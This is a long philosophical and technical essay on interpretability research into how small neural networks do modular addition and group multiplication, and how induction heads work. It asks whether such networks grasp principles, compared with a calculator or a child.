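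In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that could each do the whole task alone, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Starting from the algorithms, they tested two candidates and found 159 ways to match them to the network that passed every swap, including some for each candidate. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

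The number of explanations that fit fell when a network had to learn several operations at once, at least up to four, which suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very few cases to match. The team doubts that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough to single one out, since a rival might need only one more neuron. They also suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling the network. It is harder to do without one when asking which principle a network has grasped, because two algorithms for the same task may rest on different principles.

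### Explanation and generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter's theorem and still define implementation by causal abstraction. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if some allowed map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, and they are willing to allow any map. They argue that the strange cases lack explanatory value. When we feel that a network doesn't *really* implement an algorithm, they say, we are noticing that the algorithm would be a bad explanation of what the network does.

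They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but this record has no effect on the answer. All the variables of the obvious algorithm can be worked out from these two values. For example, if the final answer is "alike" and the first pair matches, the second pair must match too. So under a suitable map, the circuit implements the algorithm. But to change the verdict on the first pair in the way the algorithm requires, one has to replace the part of the circuit that computes the answer.

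The difference matters when we want to predict what a system will do next. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain her success by saying that she compares the verdicts on the two pairs. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to solve the task with arrows, because only the first step has to deal with the new objects. An explanation based on a contrived map would give us no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that an implementation explains a system's success on new cases only if the states that carry the algorithm's variables are ones the system would use for those cases. The same applies to predicting how the system will change with more training.

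One of Sutter's experiments supports Geiger, Harding and Icard. A flexible map had low accuracy on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, as we'd expect if it had memorised facts about particular names. But flexible maps did generalise to new examples in the team's other experiments, so a single test on fresh data won't always catch a contrived map. Geiger, Harding and Icard also stress how hard the contrived maps were to find. In the experiment on pairs, they were hard to find for only one of the three algorithms, and Sutter's team attributed that difficulty to a map that wasn't powerful enough.

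Their reply makes the first premise harder to use in an argument about grasping. If we allow any map, the premise is true of almost any network that solves its task, so it can't help show that a particular network grasps anything. If we allow only maps that explain, the premise is more informative, but whether it holds depends partly on what we want explained. That dependence is reasonable for explanations, but it is harder to accept for a claim about what a network has grasped, which shouldn't depend on anyone's interests.

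### Partial matches

Even with simple maps, the match is often incomplete. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They used rotations and swaps to find out what each layer held. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 the model had added them all. In between, no hypothesis about a subtotal was fully accurate. The most accurate was that the model had added the first two numbers, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second.

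The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete total passed every swap in every layer, but only because it includes no claim about intermediate steps. The team asks how to interpret a more specific hypothesis that passes 70% of its swaps, since it might be mostly right, or it might be completely misleading and just happen to give the right answer most of the time.

Their solution is to let different algorithms cover different inputs, and to measure both how many swaps come out as predicted and the share of inputs for which the hypothesis specifies any of the steps. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no single hypothesis could cover more than about half of the inputs without a failed swap. Combinations of hypotheses covered 75% in one case and 88% in another. When the team accepted 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered all the inputs. Implementation therefore comes in degrees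 that a single percentage can't describe.

An algorithm that matches a network perfectly isn't always the best explanation of it. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm on every input but one, where it gives a wrong answer. Strictly speaking, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us describe the odd answer as an *error*. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a related problem about which function a machine computes.

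By these standards, the claim that Nanda's network implements the Fourier algorithm is strong, because the map is simple and the ablations support it. The claim is still approximate, and Méloux's results suggest that another algorithm might fit as well, though an algorithm for 12,769 sums must produce far more correct outputs than one for XOR.

A pocket calculator meets the same standards more easily. Its engineers assigned each step to a particular part of the hardware, so nobody has to search for a mapping between them. The first premise is therefore about as well supported for the calculator as for the network.

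## Different networks, different algorithms for the same sum

The evidence that Nanda's network adds angles on a circle is good, but it comes from a few similar designs. Networks with slightly different designs learn the same sums just as accurately, and some of them seem to use the circle in another way. If one of these networks grasps a principle, the others may not grasp the same one.

### The Clock and the Pizza

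Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the procedure that Nanda's team had found. Some of their networks used a different one, which they called the "Pizza".

Like Nanda's network, both procedures start by placing *a* and *b* on a circle at the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is now 2π*k*/59. The Clock then multiplies coordinates to add the angles. The Pizza instead averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them, inside the circle.

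On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between two numbers can be used to find their sum. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half of their sum, 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, 8, but their sum, 16, is also 4 on a clock. To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle, which gives opposite directions the same result.

Absolute values, which ignore minus signs, do both jobs. If the midpoint lies at the angle *t*, then |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Neurons that replace negative values with zero can easily produce absolute values, because the outputs of one such neuron for *x* and another for −*x* add up to |*x*|. Zhong's team checked the neurons' outputs for every input and confirmed that the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how they do this and describes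 the process as numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up thin strips.

For each frequency, the two procedures give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It equals 1 when *a* = *b* and shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite and should give 8, while 2 and 8 are opposite and should give 10. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish the two pairs. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close.

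### A pair that the Pizza finds hard

One of Zhong's Pizza networks relied mainly on the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Suppose it has to add 45 and 19 modulo 59, which gives 5. At frequency 17, 45 is at 347.8 degrees and 19 is at 170.8 degrees, almost directly opposite. Their midpoint is 0.027 from the centre, so all 59 candidates score between −0.027 and 0.027.

The other two frequencies place 45 and 19 differently, so their midpoints are further from the centre. If all three frequencies count equally, the scores are:

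| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 5 at frequency 17 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Score for 5 at frequency 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Score for 5 at frequency 44 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Total for 5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Total for the best wrong answers, 25 and 44 | 1.94 | 0.82 |

The Pizza still outputs 5, but its lead is 0.07, compared with 1.06 for the Clock. For 32 + 32, which also gives 5, the Pizza's total is 3, the same as the Clock's, because the two points coincide on every circle.

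Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed circles from a trained network. With one circle left, the Pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of *a* − *b*. With three circles it got 91.4%, although a footnote gives 99.7% for the same three. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

The Pizza network also had a second set of circles, with double the original frequencies. Doubling the frequency puts nearly opposite points next to each other. At frequency 34, for example, 45 and 19 are one place apart. So these extra circles can give strong scores where the original ones give weak scores. But on their own they got only 16.7% of sums right, and they contributed little to the finished network's answers. The team suspects that they formed early in training to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later shrank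 their influence.

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that frequencies can also be redundant in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time. The network used six frequencies to add modulo 113. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing three reduced it to 87.3% and removing four reduced it to 28.3%.

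### Which networks use which

In the networks Zhong's team studied, whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended largely on attention. Attention heads normally learn how much weight to give each token, which lets them multiply one quantity by another. The team added a setting, the attention rate, that controls how much of the learned weighting remains. At 1 the network is a standard transformer, and at 0 every token gets the same weight, so the heads can only add.

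Networks with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza, and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. The team's explanation is that extra width helps the neurons more than it helps the attention heads. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

The team used two tests to tell the procedures apart. In one, they moved the point for *a* slightly, then moved the point for *b* by the same amount, and compared the effects on a score. In the Pizza, only the midpoint matters, so the effects are the same. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between the two effects was 0.99 for a typical Pizza network and 0.33 for a typical Clock network.

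The other test measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mainly on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza's formula predicts. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. When the Pizza network was cut down to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

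Many networks used neither procedure. Of Zhong's one-layer networks that got every unseen sum right, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the team's strict measure. Others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the team did not work out how those networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

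### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the distinction. The team studied hundreds of networks that add modulo 59, treating all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. In both the Clock type and the Pizza type, most neurons received a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and the two waves usually peaked at the same place. When the peaks match, the group contains only the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. The team also found the Pizza's flat disc in a Clock network from Zhong's own collection. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but that training does not produce it.

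Their measurements suggest a difference of degree. Comparing where neurons fire most strongly, they found a gap of 0.034 between the Clock and Pizza types, and a gap of 0.199 between the Pizza type and a network that keeps the two points side by side without adding them. But on Zhong's test of moving the points, the gap between the Clock and Pizza types was 0.775, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves label a very strong difference. They also found that neither of Zhong's tests always separates the two types. Their explanation is that learned attention multiplies only weakly, so a few neurons in the Clock type receive a wave in *a* + *b* and the rest receive the same input as in the Pizza type.

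In Nanda's network, as we saw, plain waves in *a* + *b* accounted for at least 93% of the variation in each quantity that the output weights take as input. In a pure Pizza, those quantities would also carry the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, and plain waves would account for only about 81%. So at its output Nanda's network behaves more like a Clock than a Pizza, whatever its neurons receive. It was also trained on only 30% of the table, while the networks in the newer study were trained on 90%.

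### The dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar argument about a harder task, and this time both sides studied the same kind of network. Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. When combining three members in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighboring pair is combined first. One member leaves every other unchanged, and for each member, some member undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

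*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the unseen cases in experiments of this kind contain only familiar elements in new combinations. A network can get them right only by learning how the elements combine.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In the proposed algorithm, the network multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate *c*. It scores *c* by adding the numbers on the diagonal of the final matrix. If *c* is right, the matrices cancel to leave one that changes nothing, and this sum is as large as it can be. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the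 algorithm becomes the Clock.

For the 120 rearrangements, scores computed from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting the rest did not worsen the network's performance. Networks from different training runs used different sets of matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles but not exact circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and could not find the matrix multiplication, except in one trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found cosets instead. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and a coset is the set made by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. On a clock face, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup, and adding 1 to each gives the coset 1, 4, 7 and 10.

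The rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset. One neuron that Stander's team describes tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to it. One rearrangement takes object 1 to some intermediate place, and the other takes the object at some place to place 5. The neuron receives a number for each of these two places, with opposite signs. If the places match, the numbers cancel and the neuron doesn't fire. If the neuron fires, the combined rearrangement doesn't send object 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to single out any of the 120 rearrangements.

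Over 99% of the neurons in Stander's networks followed cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. When the team replaced the neurons' usual non-linear step with an absolute value, error fell to almost nothing. Their coset account predicts this, because every mismatch then makes a neuron fire. They argued that the matrix account does not predict it. They also argued that the evidence for matrices fits cosets too, because counting the cosets that two rearrangements share gives scores that look like matrix scores.

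Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described real features of the neurons but neither had fully explained the network. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of points among themselves. For rearrangements of four objects, for example, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. All the rearrangements that move a given corner to the same place form a coset. A neuron that uses these corners therefore belongs to one set of matrices, as Chughtai's team found, and also follows cosets, as Stander's team found.

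Wu's team tested explanations of how a network works by using them to prove its accuracy. Running every input also establishes the accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. The team trained 100 networks on the 120 rearrangements and wrote programs that turned each explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The coset explanation alone guaranteed nothing for any network. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and when the team inspected these, many did not fit the explanation.

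Neither a successful experiment nor a failed proof settles whether the coset explanation is right. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's experiments on a network for which that explanation cannot be correct, and the results still favoured it. They also warn that their proof for the coset explanation may have failed because they built it too pessimistically.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

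McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, if a modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor other than 1, the remainders after division by each factor determine the remainder after division by the modulus. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 12 = 3 × 4. An hour that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11, and an hour that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 must be 1, 5 or 9. Each of these sets is a coset, and 5 is the only hour in both.

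A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. In the worked example, 55 + 71 modulo 113, frequency 1 leaves 12, 13 and 14 as the leading candidates, and frequency 50 leaves 13, 65 and 74. Only 13 is in both sets. Each frequency rules out a different group of wrong answers, as each factor does in the theorem.

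The team proved that a neuron that follows a wave of the kind they describe fires only on an approximate coset or a combination of them. They then fitted such waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers. In many of these networks, replacing the neurons with their fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. They also calculated that a network needs only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in their networks did grow logarithmically. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as we'd expect if they were using something like the theorem.

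They compare the abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of one point before moving on. Programmers can write breadth-first search in many ways, and it is still the same algorithm. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza would be two implementations of the same abstract algorithm.

The analogy has limits. The plan covers both procedures partly because it doesn't specify how the network combines *a* and *b*, the step where the procedures differ. The extension to other groups is a conjecture, since McCracken's team tested only modular addition. For permutations they relied on Stander's results, which they think refuted the claim that the matrix account holds for every group. Wu's results are more favorable to that account. The McCracken paper also shares several authors with the study that found the Clock and Pizza types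 nearly the same, so the two aren't independent support.

### Which of these is the principle?

Suppose a pure Clock network and a pure Pizza network each get all 3,481 sums modulo 59 right. A child who has learned to carry digits can do the same sums. To add 45 and 19, she adds 5 and 9, writes down 4 and carries 1, gets 64, and subtracts 59 to leave 5. Whether all three could be grasping the same principle depends on what we think makes two principles the same.

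One view is that the function a system computes determines the principle involved, so any two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs share a principle. The Clock, the Pizza and the child would then all share one, and we could compare what the networks understand without settling the dispute between Zhong's team and Moisescu-Pareja's. But a lookup table with 3,481 entries computes this function too, so it would also share the principle, though nothing in it explains why the answers are right. The child is another problem for this view, because she can add 245 and 319 by the same method, and she matches the networks only if we ignore most of what that method can do.

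Another view is that each algorithm has its own principle. The Clock's principle might be that multiplying coordinates adds angles, the Pizza's that a midpoint lies at half the total angle, and the child's that ten units make one ten. This view draws on the internal evidence, and the differences between these principles help to predict mistakes. If we added random noise to the scores, the Pizza would go wrong most often on pairs that are nearly opposite, such as 45 and 19. The Clock would have no such weak pairs, and a tired child would probably go wrong on sums that need a carry.

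If a different algorithm meant a different principle, small changes in method would change what a system grasps. A hybrid network would grasp two principles at once, and raising the attention rate a little could replace one principle with another. Two adults who both know why whole laps make no difference would grasp different principles if one carried digits and the other counted round a circle. The number of principles would also depend on how finely we describe an algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm on McCracken's description and two on Zhong's, but it would be odd if our choice of description changed what the networks had understood.

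The remaining view is that the principle is whatever the different algorithms have in common. This fits the ordinary idea that people can understand the same thing but calculate differently. But what the algorithms have in common depends on which ones we compare. The Clock and the Pizza share circles, frequencies and the plan of narrowing down the candidates. The child uses none of these, so if the approximate remainder theorem is the principle, she does not grasp it, even if she can explain why she subtracts 59. If we include her, the algorithms share only the fact that adding or subtracting multiples of 59 leaves the answer unchanged. If we also include the lookup table, they share only the function they compute.

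We therefore need a reason to include the child and leave out the table. Wu's method of testing explanations suggests one, although his team did not propose it for this purpose. To prove that the child's method works for every sum, we need to show only once that taking 59 away from a total removes one lap. In the Clock, adding 59 to a total rotates the angle by a whole number of turns, so the score stays the same. In the Pizza, it rotates the midpoint's angle by a whole number of half turns, which the absolute values cancel. To prove that the table is right, we would have to check its entries one by one.

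By this test, the Clock, the Pizza and the child's method all rest on the same principle, but the table does not. For the Pizza, we must also prove that no pair of numbers gives too weak a signal on all the circles at once. That step concerns *a* − *b*, which has nothing to do with why the answer is right. For both networks, we must also show that their frequencies separate the right answer from the other answers, a step the child's method doesn't need.

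This version of the shared-principle view is the most plausible of the three, and it supports the second premise of the case for the network, that the algorithm embodies the principle. It does so for both the Clock and the Pizza, even if they turn out to be different algorithms. But a calculator programmed with the child's method would pass the same test, as would a child who subtracts 59 only because her teacher told her to.

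## Three kinds of generality, tested on induction heads

The case for the network is that it implements a general algorithm, and on the most modest proposal about grasping, any system that is general enough grasps the principle. But "general" can mean at least three things, and a system can be general in one sense without being general in the others.

Coverage means getting every case in a fixed domain right. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 cases, and Nanda's network gets nearly all of them right. A complete lookup table also has coverage, because coverage depends only on the answers.

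Content-indifference means working the same way whatever the materials are. We can test for it by replacing each item in a problem with another, making the same replacements in the answer, and checking whether the answer is still right. "All apples are fruits, all fruits are plants, so all apples are plants" passes, because the inference stays valid whatever nouns we put in. Addition modulo 113 fails. If we replace 55 with 60 and 71 with 80, the correct equation 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 60 + 80 = 13, but the right answer is 27.

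Extrapolation means correctly handling cases outside the range covered in training. For example, a child extrapolates by adding six-digit numbers correctly after practising carrying only on three-digit numbers.

### How an induction head works

The best-known example of content-indifference in a neural network is the induction head, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found in very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An induction head continues sequences that have occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again, the head makes "Jordan" more likely as the next token.

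A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and attention heads move information from one list to another. Each head calculates a *query* from the current token's list, and a *key* and a *value* from the list of each token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head adds to the current token's list. The keys therefore determine which tokens the head gets information from, and the values determine what information it gets.

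An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose each word in the text "Michael Jordan jumped and Michael" is one token.

The earlier head matches tokens by position. For every token, it finds the one immediately before and adds a mark identifying it to the current token's list. The list for "Jordan" now contains a mark that means "comes after Michael", and the list for "jumped" contains one that means "comes after Jordan".

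The induction head then processes the second "Michael". Its query represents "Michael", but its keys come from the marks, not the tokens themselves, so the query matches the key at "Jordan". The value there is "Jordan" itself, so the head copies "Jordan" into the current list, which raises the score of "Jordan" as the next token.

The same steps work on a string of random words:

| Position | Text | Mark | Random string | Mark |
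|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael | (start) | kite | (start) |
| 2 | **Jordan** | after Michael | **seven** | after kite |
| 3 | jumped | after Jordan | blue | after seven |
| 4 | and | after jumped | door | after blue |
| 5 | Michael | after and | kite | after door |

At position 5, the head copies the word in bold. If "seven" comes next in the random string, it becomes the current token, and the head finds "blue" in the same way. The head can repeat the whole string like this.

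Without the marks, the query for "Michael" would match the first "Michael", and the head would copy the wrong word. A one-layer transformer can't have an induction head because it has no earlier head to make the marks. Elhage's team found that one-layer transformers without neuron layers amount to tables of statistics, such as how much more likely token C becomes if the current token is B and A appeared earlier. They wrote that with two layers, a model becomes "something much more like a computer program running an algorithm".

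They tested this by giving a two-layer model a string of tokens drawn at random from its whole vocabulary and repeated three times. On the first pass there was nothing to match, so the induction heads attended to a marker at the start of the text, which had no effect. On the later passes the heads attended to the right tokens. Statistics about which words go together could not have helped, because the order was random.

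If a real text mentions both Michael Jordan and Michael Faraday, two tokens have the mark "after Michael". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that tokens such as "the" and "New" often have many possible successors even within a single text. Some induction heads reduce this ambiguity by matching on more than one preceding token.

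*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that induction heads in GPT-2 can also work in another way, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. As with the Clock and the Pizza, two algorithms produce the same behaviour.

### From copying to learning from examples

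Language models can improve at a task using only the text they are given, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Olsson's team, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analyzes 34 transformers during training and the effects of disabling attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, and at the same point the models became much better at using earlier text (in-context learning). When researchers changed a network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. In small models with only attention layers, removing the heads removed almost all in-context learning. For the largest models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the paper describes its overall case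 as circumstantial.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later studied how the heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, the amount of text the network processes at once, so doubling the context makes the wait about four times as long.

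Some heads in Olsson's largest models did more than copy. The team wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number shows whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same kind. For "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "gray bird", which shares a word with it. Another head helped to translate between English, French and German. Both heads also copied random tokens, so they met the team's definition of an induction head.

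These heads are more useful than a pure copier, but they depend more on content. To match "bird" with "fish", a head must respond to the fact that both are animals, which it could not do if we replaced the words with meaningless tokens.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied four language models with about seven or eight billion weights each and found that the two kinds of copying depend largely on different heads. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept-level heads copy the meaning of a whole word. If a model splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", a token-level head about to copy the word attends to "window". A concept-level head attends to "ane" instead, because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

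When the team disabled the concept-level heads, the models got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. When the team disabled the token-level heads instead, the models could no longer copy nonsense, but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word.

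Another experiment shows what information the concept-level heads carry. The team took these heads' outputs while Llama 2 was translating a word such as "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The two kinds of head aren't perfectly separate, though, since some do a bit of both. Disabling token-level heads also gave less clear results in one of the four models, Pythia.

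The larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, has held up less well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. They gave 12 language models prompts with ten worked examples and one new question, and disabled each kind of head in turn.

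Disabling function-vector heads did much more damage than disabling induction heads. Disabling induction heads also seemed to matter at first, but some heads are of both kinds. When Yin and Steinhardt left the main function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as removing heads at random.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Olsson's team measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and that none changed the other way. They suggest that copying may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism.

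Induction heads still seem essential when a model has only the tokens to go on. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure* tested models on artificial token sequences whose pattern the models had to infer from the context. With every induction head disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. But disabling every induction head also disables any that also act as function-vector heads, so the experiment doesn't isolate copying as cleanly as Yin and Steinhardt's does.

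### How the two circuits score

We can now compare the Fourier circuit, which adds numbers by adding angles, with a token-level induction head.

| | Fourier circuit | Token-level induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sums modulo 113 | Exact repeats in which each token has had only one successor |
| Content-indifference | No, since the answer depends on which numbers it adds | Yes, for tokens the model has learned well |
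| Extrapolation | No, since it handles only the 113 numbers it trained on | Yes, to strings unlike any in training, if they repeat |

The unseen sums that the Fourier circuit got right were new pairs of numbers from the training data, so its success on them wasn't extrapolation. Each number appears in 225 of the 12,769 possible sums, and about 68 of those were in the training set. Every whole number has an angle, so the algorithm could in principle add 500 and 900 modulo 113 and get 44. The trained network can't do this, because it has no token for 500.

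The induction head's generality across tokens also has limits. Feucht's team drew their "random" tokens by shuffling real documents, because tokens that were rare in a model's training data can distort the results. The head can handle strange combinations of tokens, but only if the model learned those tokens in training.

The induction head does better than the Fourier circuit on two of the three measures. Yet Beckmann and Queloz credit the Fourier circuit with principled understanding and deny it to the induction head, so they must be relying on something other than content-indifference or extrapolation.

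### Is "what followed before will follow again" a principle?

Beckmann and Queloz call the induction head a general procedure, and they value it for working the same way whatever the content. They contrast it with a learned link between two particular things, such as a strong connection from a network's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge to its representation of San Francisco. That connection encodes one fact and is useless for anything else, whereas the induction head does the same thing for Marie Curie, Harry Potter or random tokens. In a footnote, they cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2021 work on why representations that are not specific to a content matter in neural networks. But they say that the head "still falls short of embodying a principle connecting facts", and they treat it as a first step towards one.

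One could argue that the head does embody a principle, that what followed before will follow again. Olsson's team named induction heads after inductive reasoning, in which we see B follow A and expect it to do so again. People rely on this reasoning all the time, but David Hume argued that nobody can justify it without assuming it, so it would be unfair to expect a deeper justification from a network.

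The proof test from the previous section gives this argument some support. A method passes if one short argument can show that it is right in every case. Suppose a string contains no token twice and the text repeats it exactly. During the repeat, the head copies the token that followed the current one the first time, and since the string is repeating, that token comes next. This reasoning holds for any tokens, so the head passes, as the Clock and the Pizza did. If the Fourier circuit embodies a principle because one argument covers all its cases, it is hard to deny that the induction head does too.

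But a principle should also explain why the answers come out as they do. In modular addition, the reason is that adding a multiple of the modulus doesn't change the answer, and the circuit uses this fact directly. A repeated phrase helps predict what comes next because writers keep returning to the same people and subjects, or because an experimenter has pasted the same string in twice. Nothing in the induction head corresponds to these reasons.

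Suppose a text describes a rota in which Anna hands over to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla to Anna. On the next round, nobody may hand over to the same colleague again, so Anna must hand over to Carla. The induction head would still favour Ben. Other parts of a language model might correct the mistake, but the head's own rule fails here. Elhage's team state that the rule depends on repeated sequences being more likely to recur. Whether they are depends on the text, and the head does not check this.

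A defender could restrict the principle to texts that repeat themselves. It would then have no exceptions, but it would amount to little more than the claim that a repeating text repeats. Without the restriction, the principle is substantial, but it is only a tendency and doesn't explain why the answer is right in a particular case.

The principle of modular addition is also partly a matter of definition, since starting again from zero is what "modulo" means. But the fact that a full lap changes nothing connects different sums with one another. It explains why 55 + 71 gives the same answer as 6 + 7 on a circle with 113 places but not on one with 114. The induction head's rule doesn't connect cases in this way, since learning that "Jordan" followed "Michael" doesn't help us predict what follows "kite".

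Beckmann and Queloz are right that the induction head's principle is at best a thin one, though the head differs from the Fourier circuit only in degree. Content-indifference is not enough for grasping a principle. A few lines of code could search a text for the last occurrence of a word and copy whatever came after it, and that code would be more reliably content-indifferent than any trained head. Content-indifference isn't necessary either, because no correct method of adding can pass the substitution test, including the method of someone who fully understands addition.

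The network doesn't do better than the calculator on coverage or extrapolation either. An eight-digit calculator can add about five quadrillion pairs of whole numbers without running out of digits, while the network handles 12,769. The calculator has no training range to go beyond, but it also gets new sums right. If generality were enough for grasping a principle, the calculator would have a stronger claim to it than the network.

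## From a procedure to the principle behind it

Generality doesn't set the network apart from the calculator, so the case for the network must rest on its second premise, that the algorithm embodies the principle behind the sums. Beckmann and Queloz argue for this premise at length, starting from a view of what understanding is.

### Connecting things, facts and rules

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding a subject means seeing how its parts connect, and that a person can know many separate facts about it without seeing this. The idea has a long history in philosophy, and Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote of understanding as "seeing connections". Beckmann and Queloz describe three tiers of understanding in language models, each with its own kind of connection.

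Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers found an internal pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, or when a picture showed it. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern affects what the model does.

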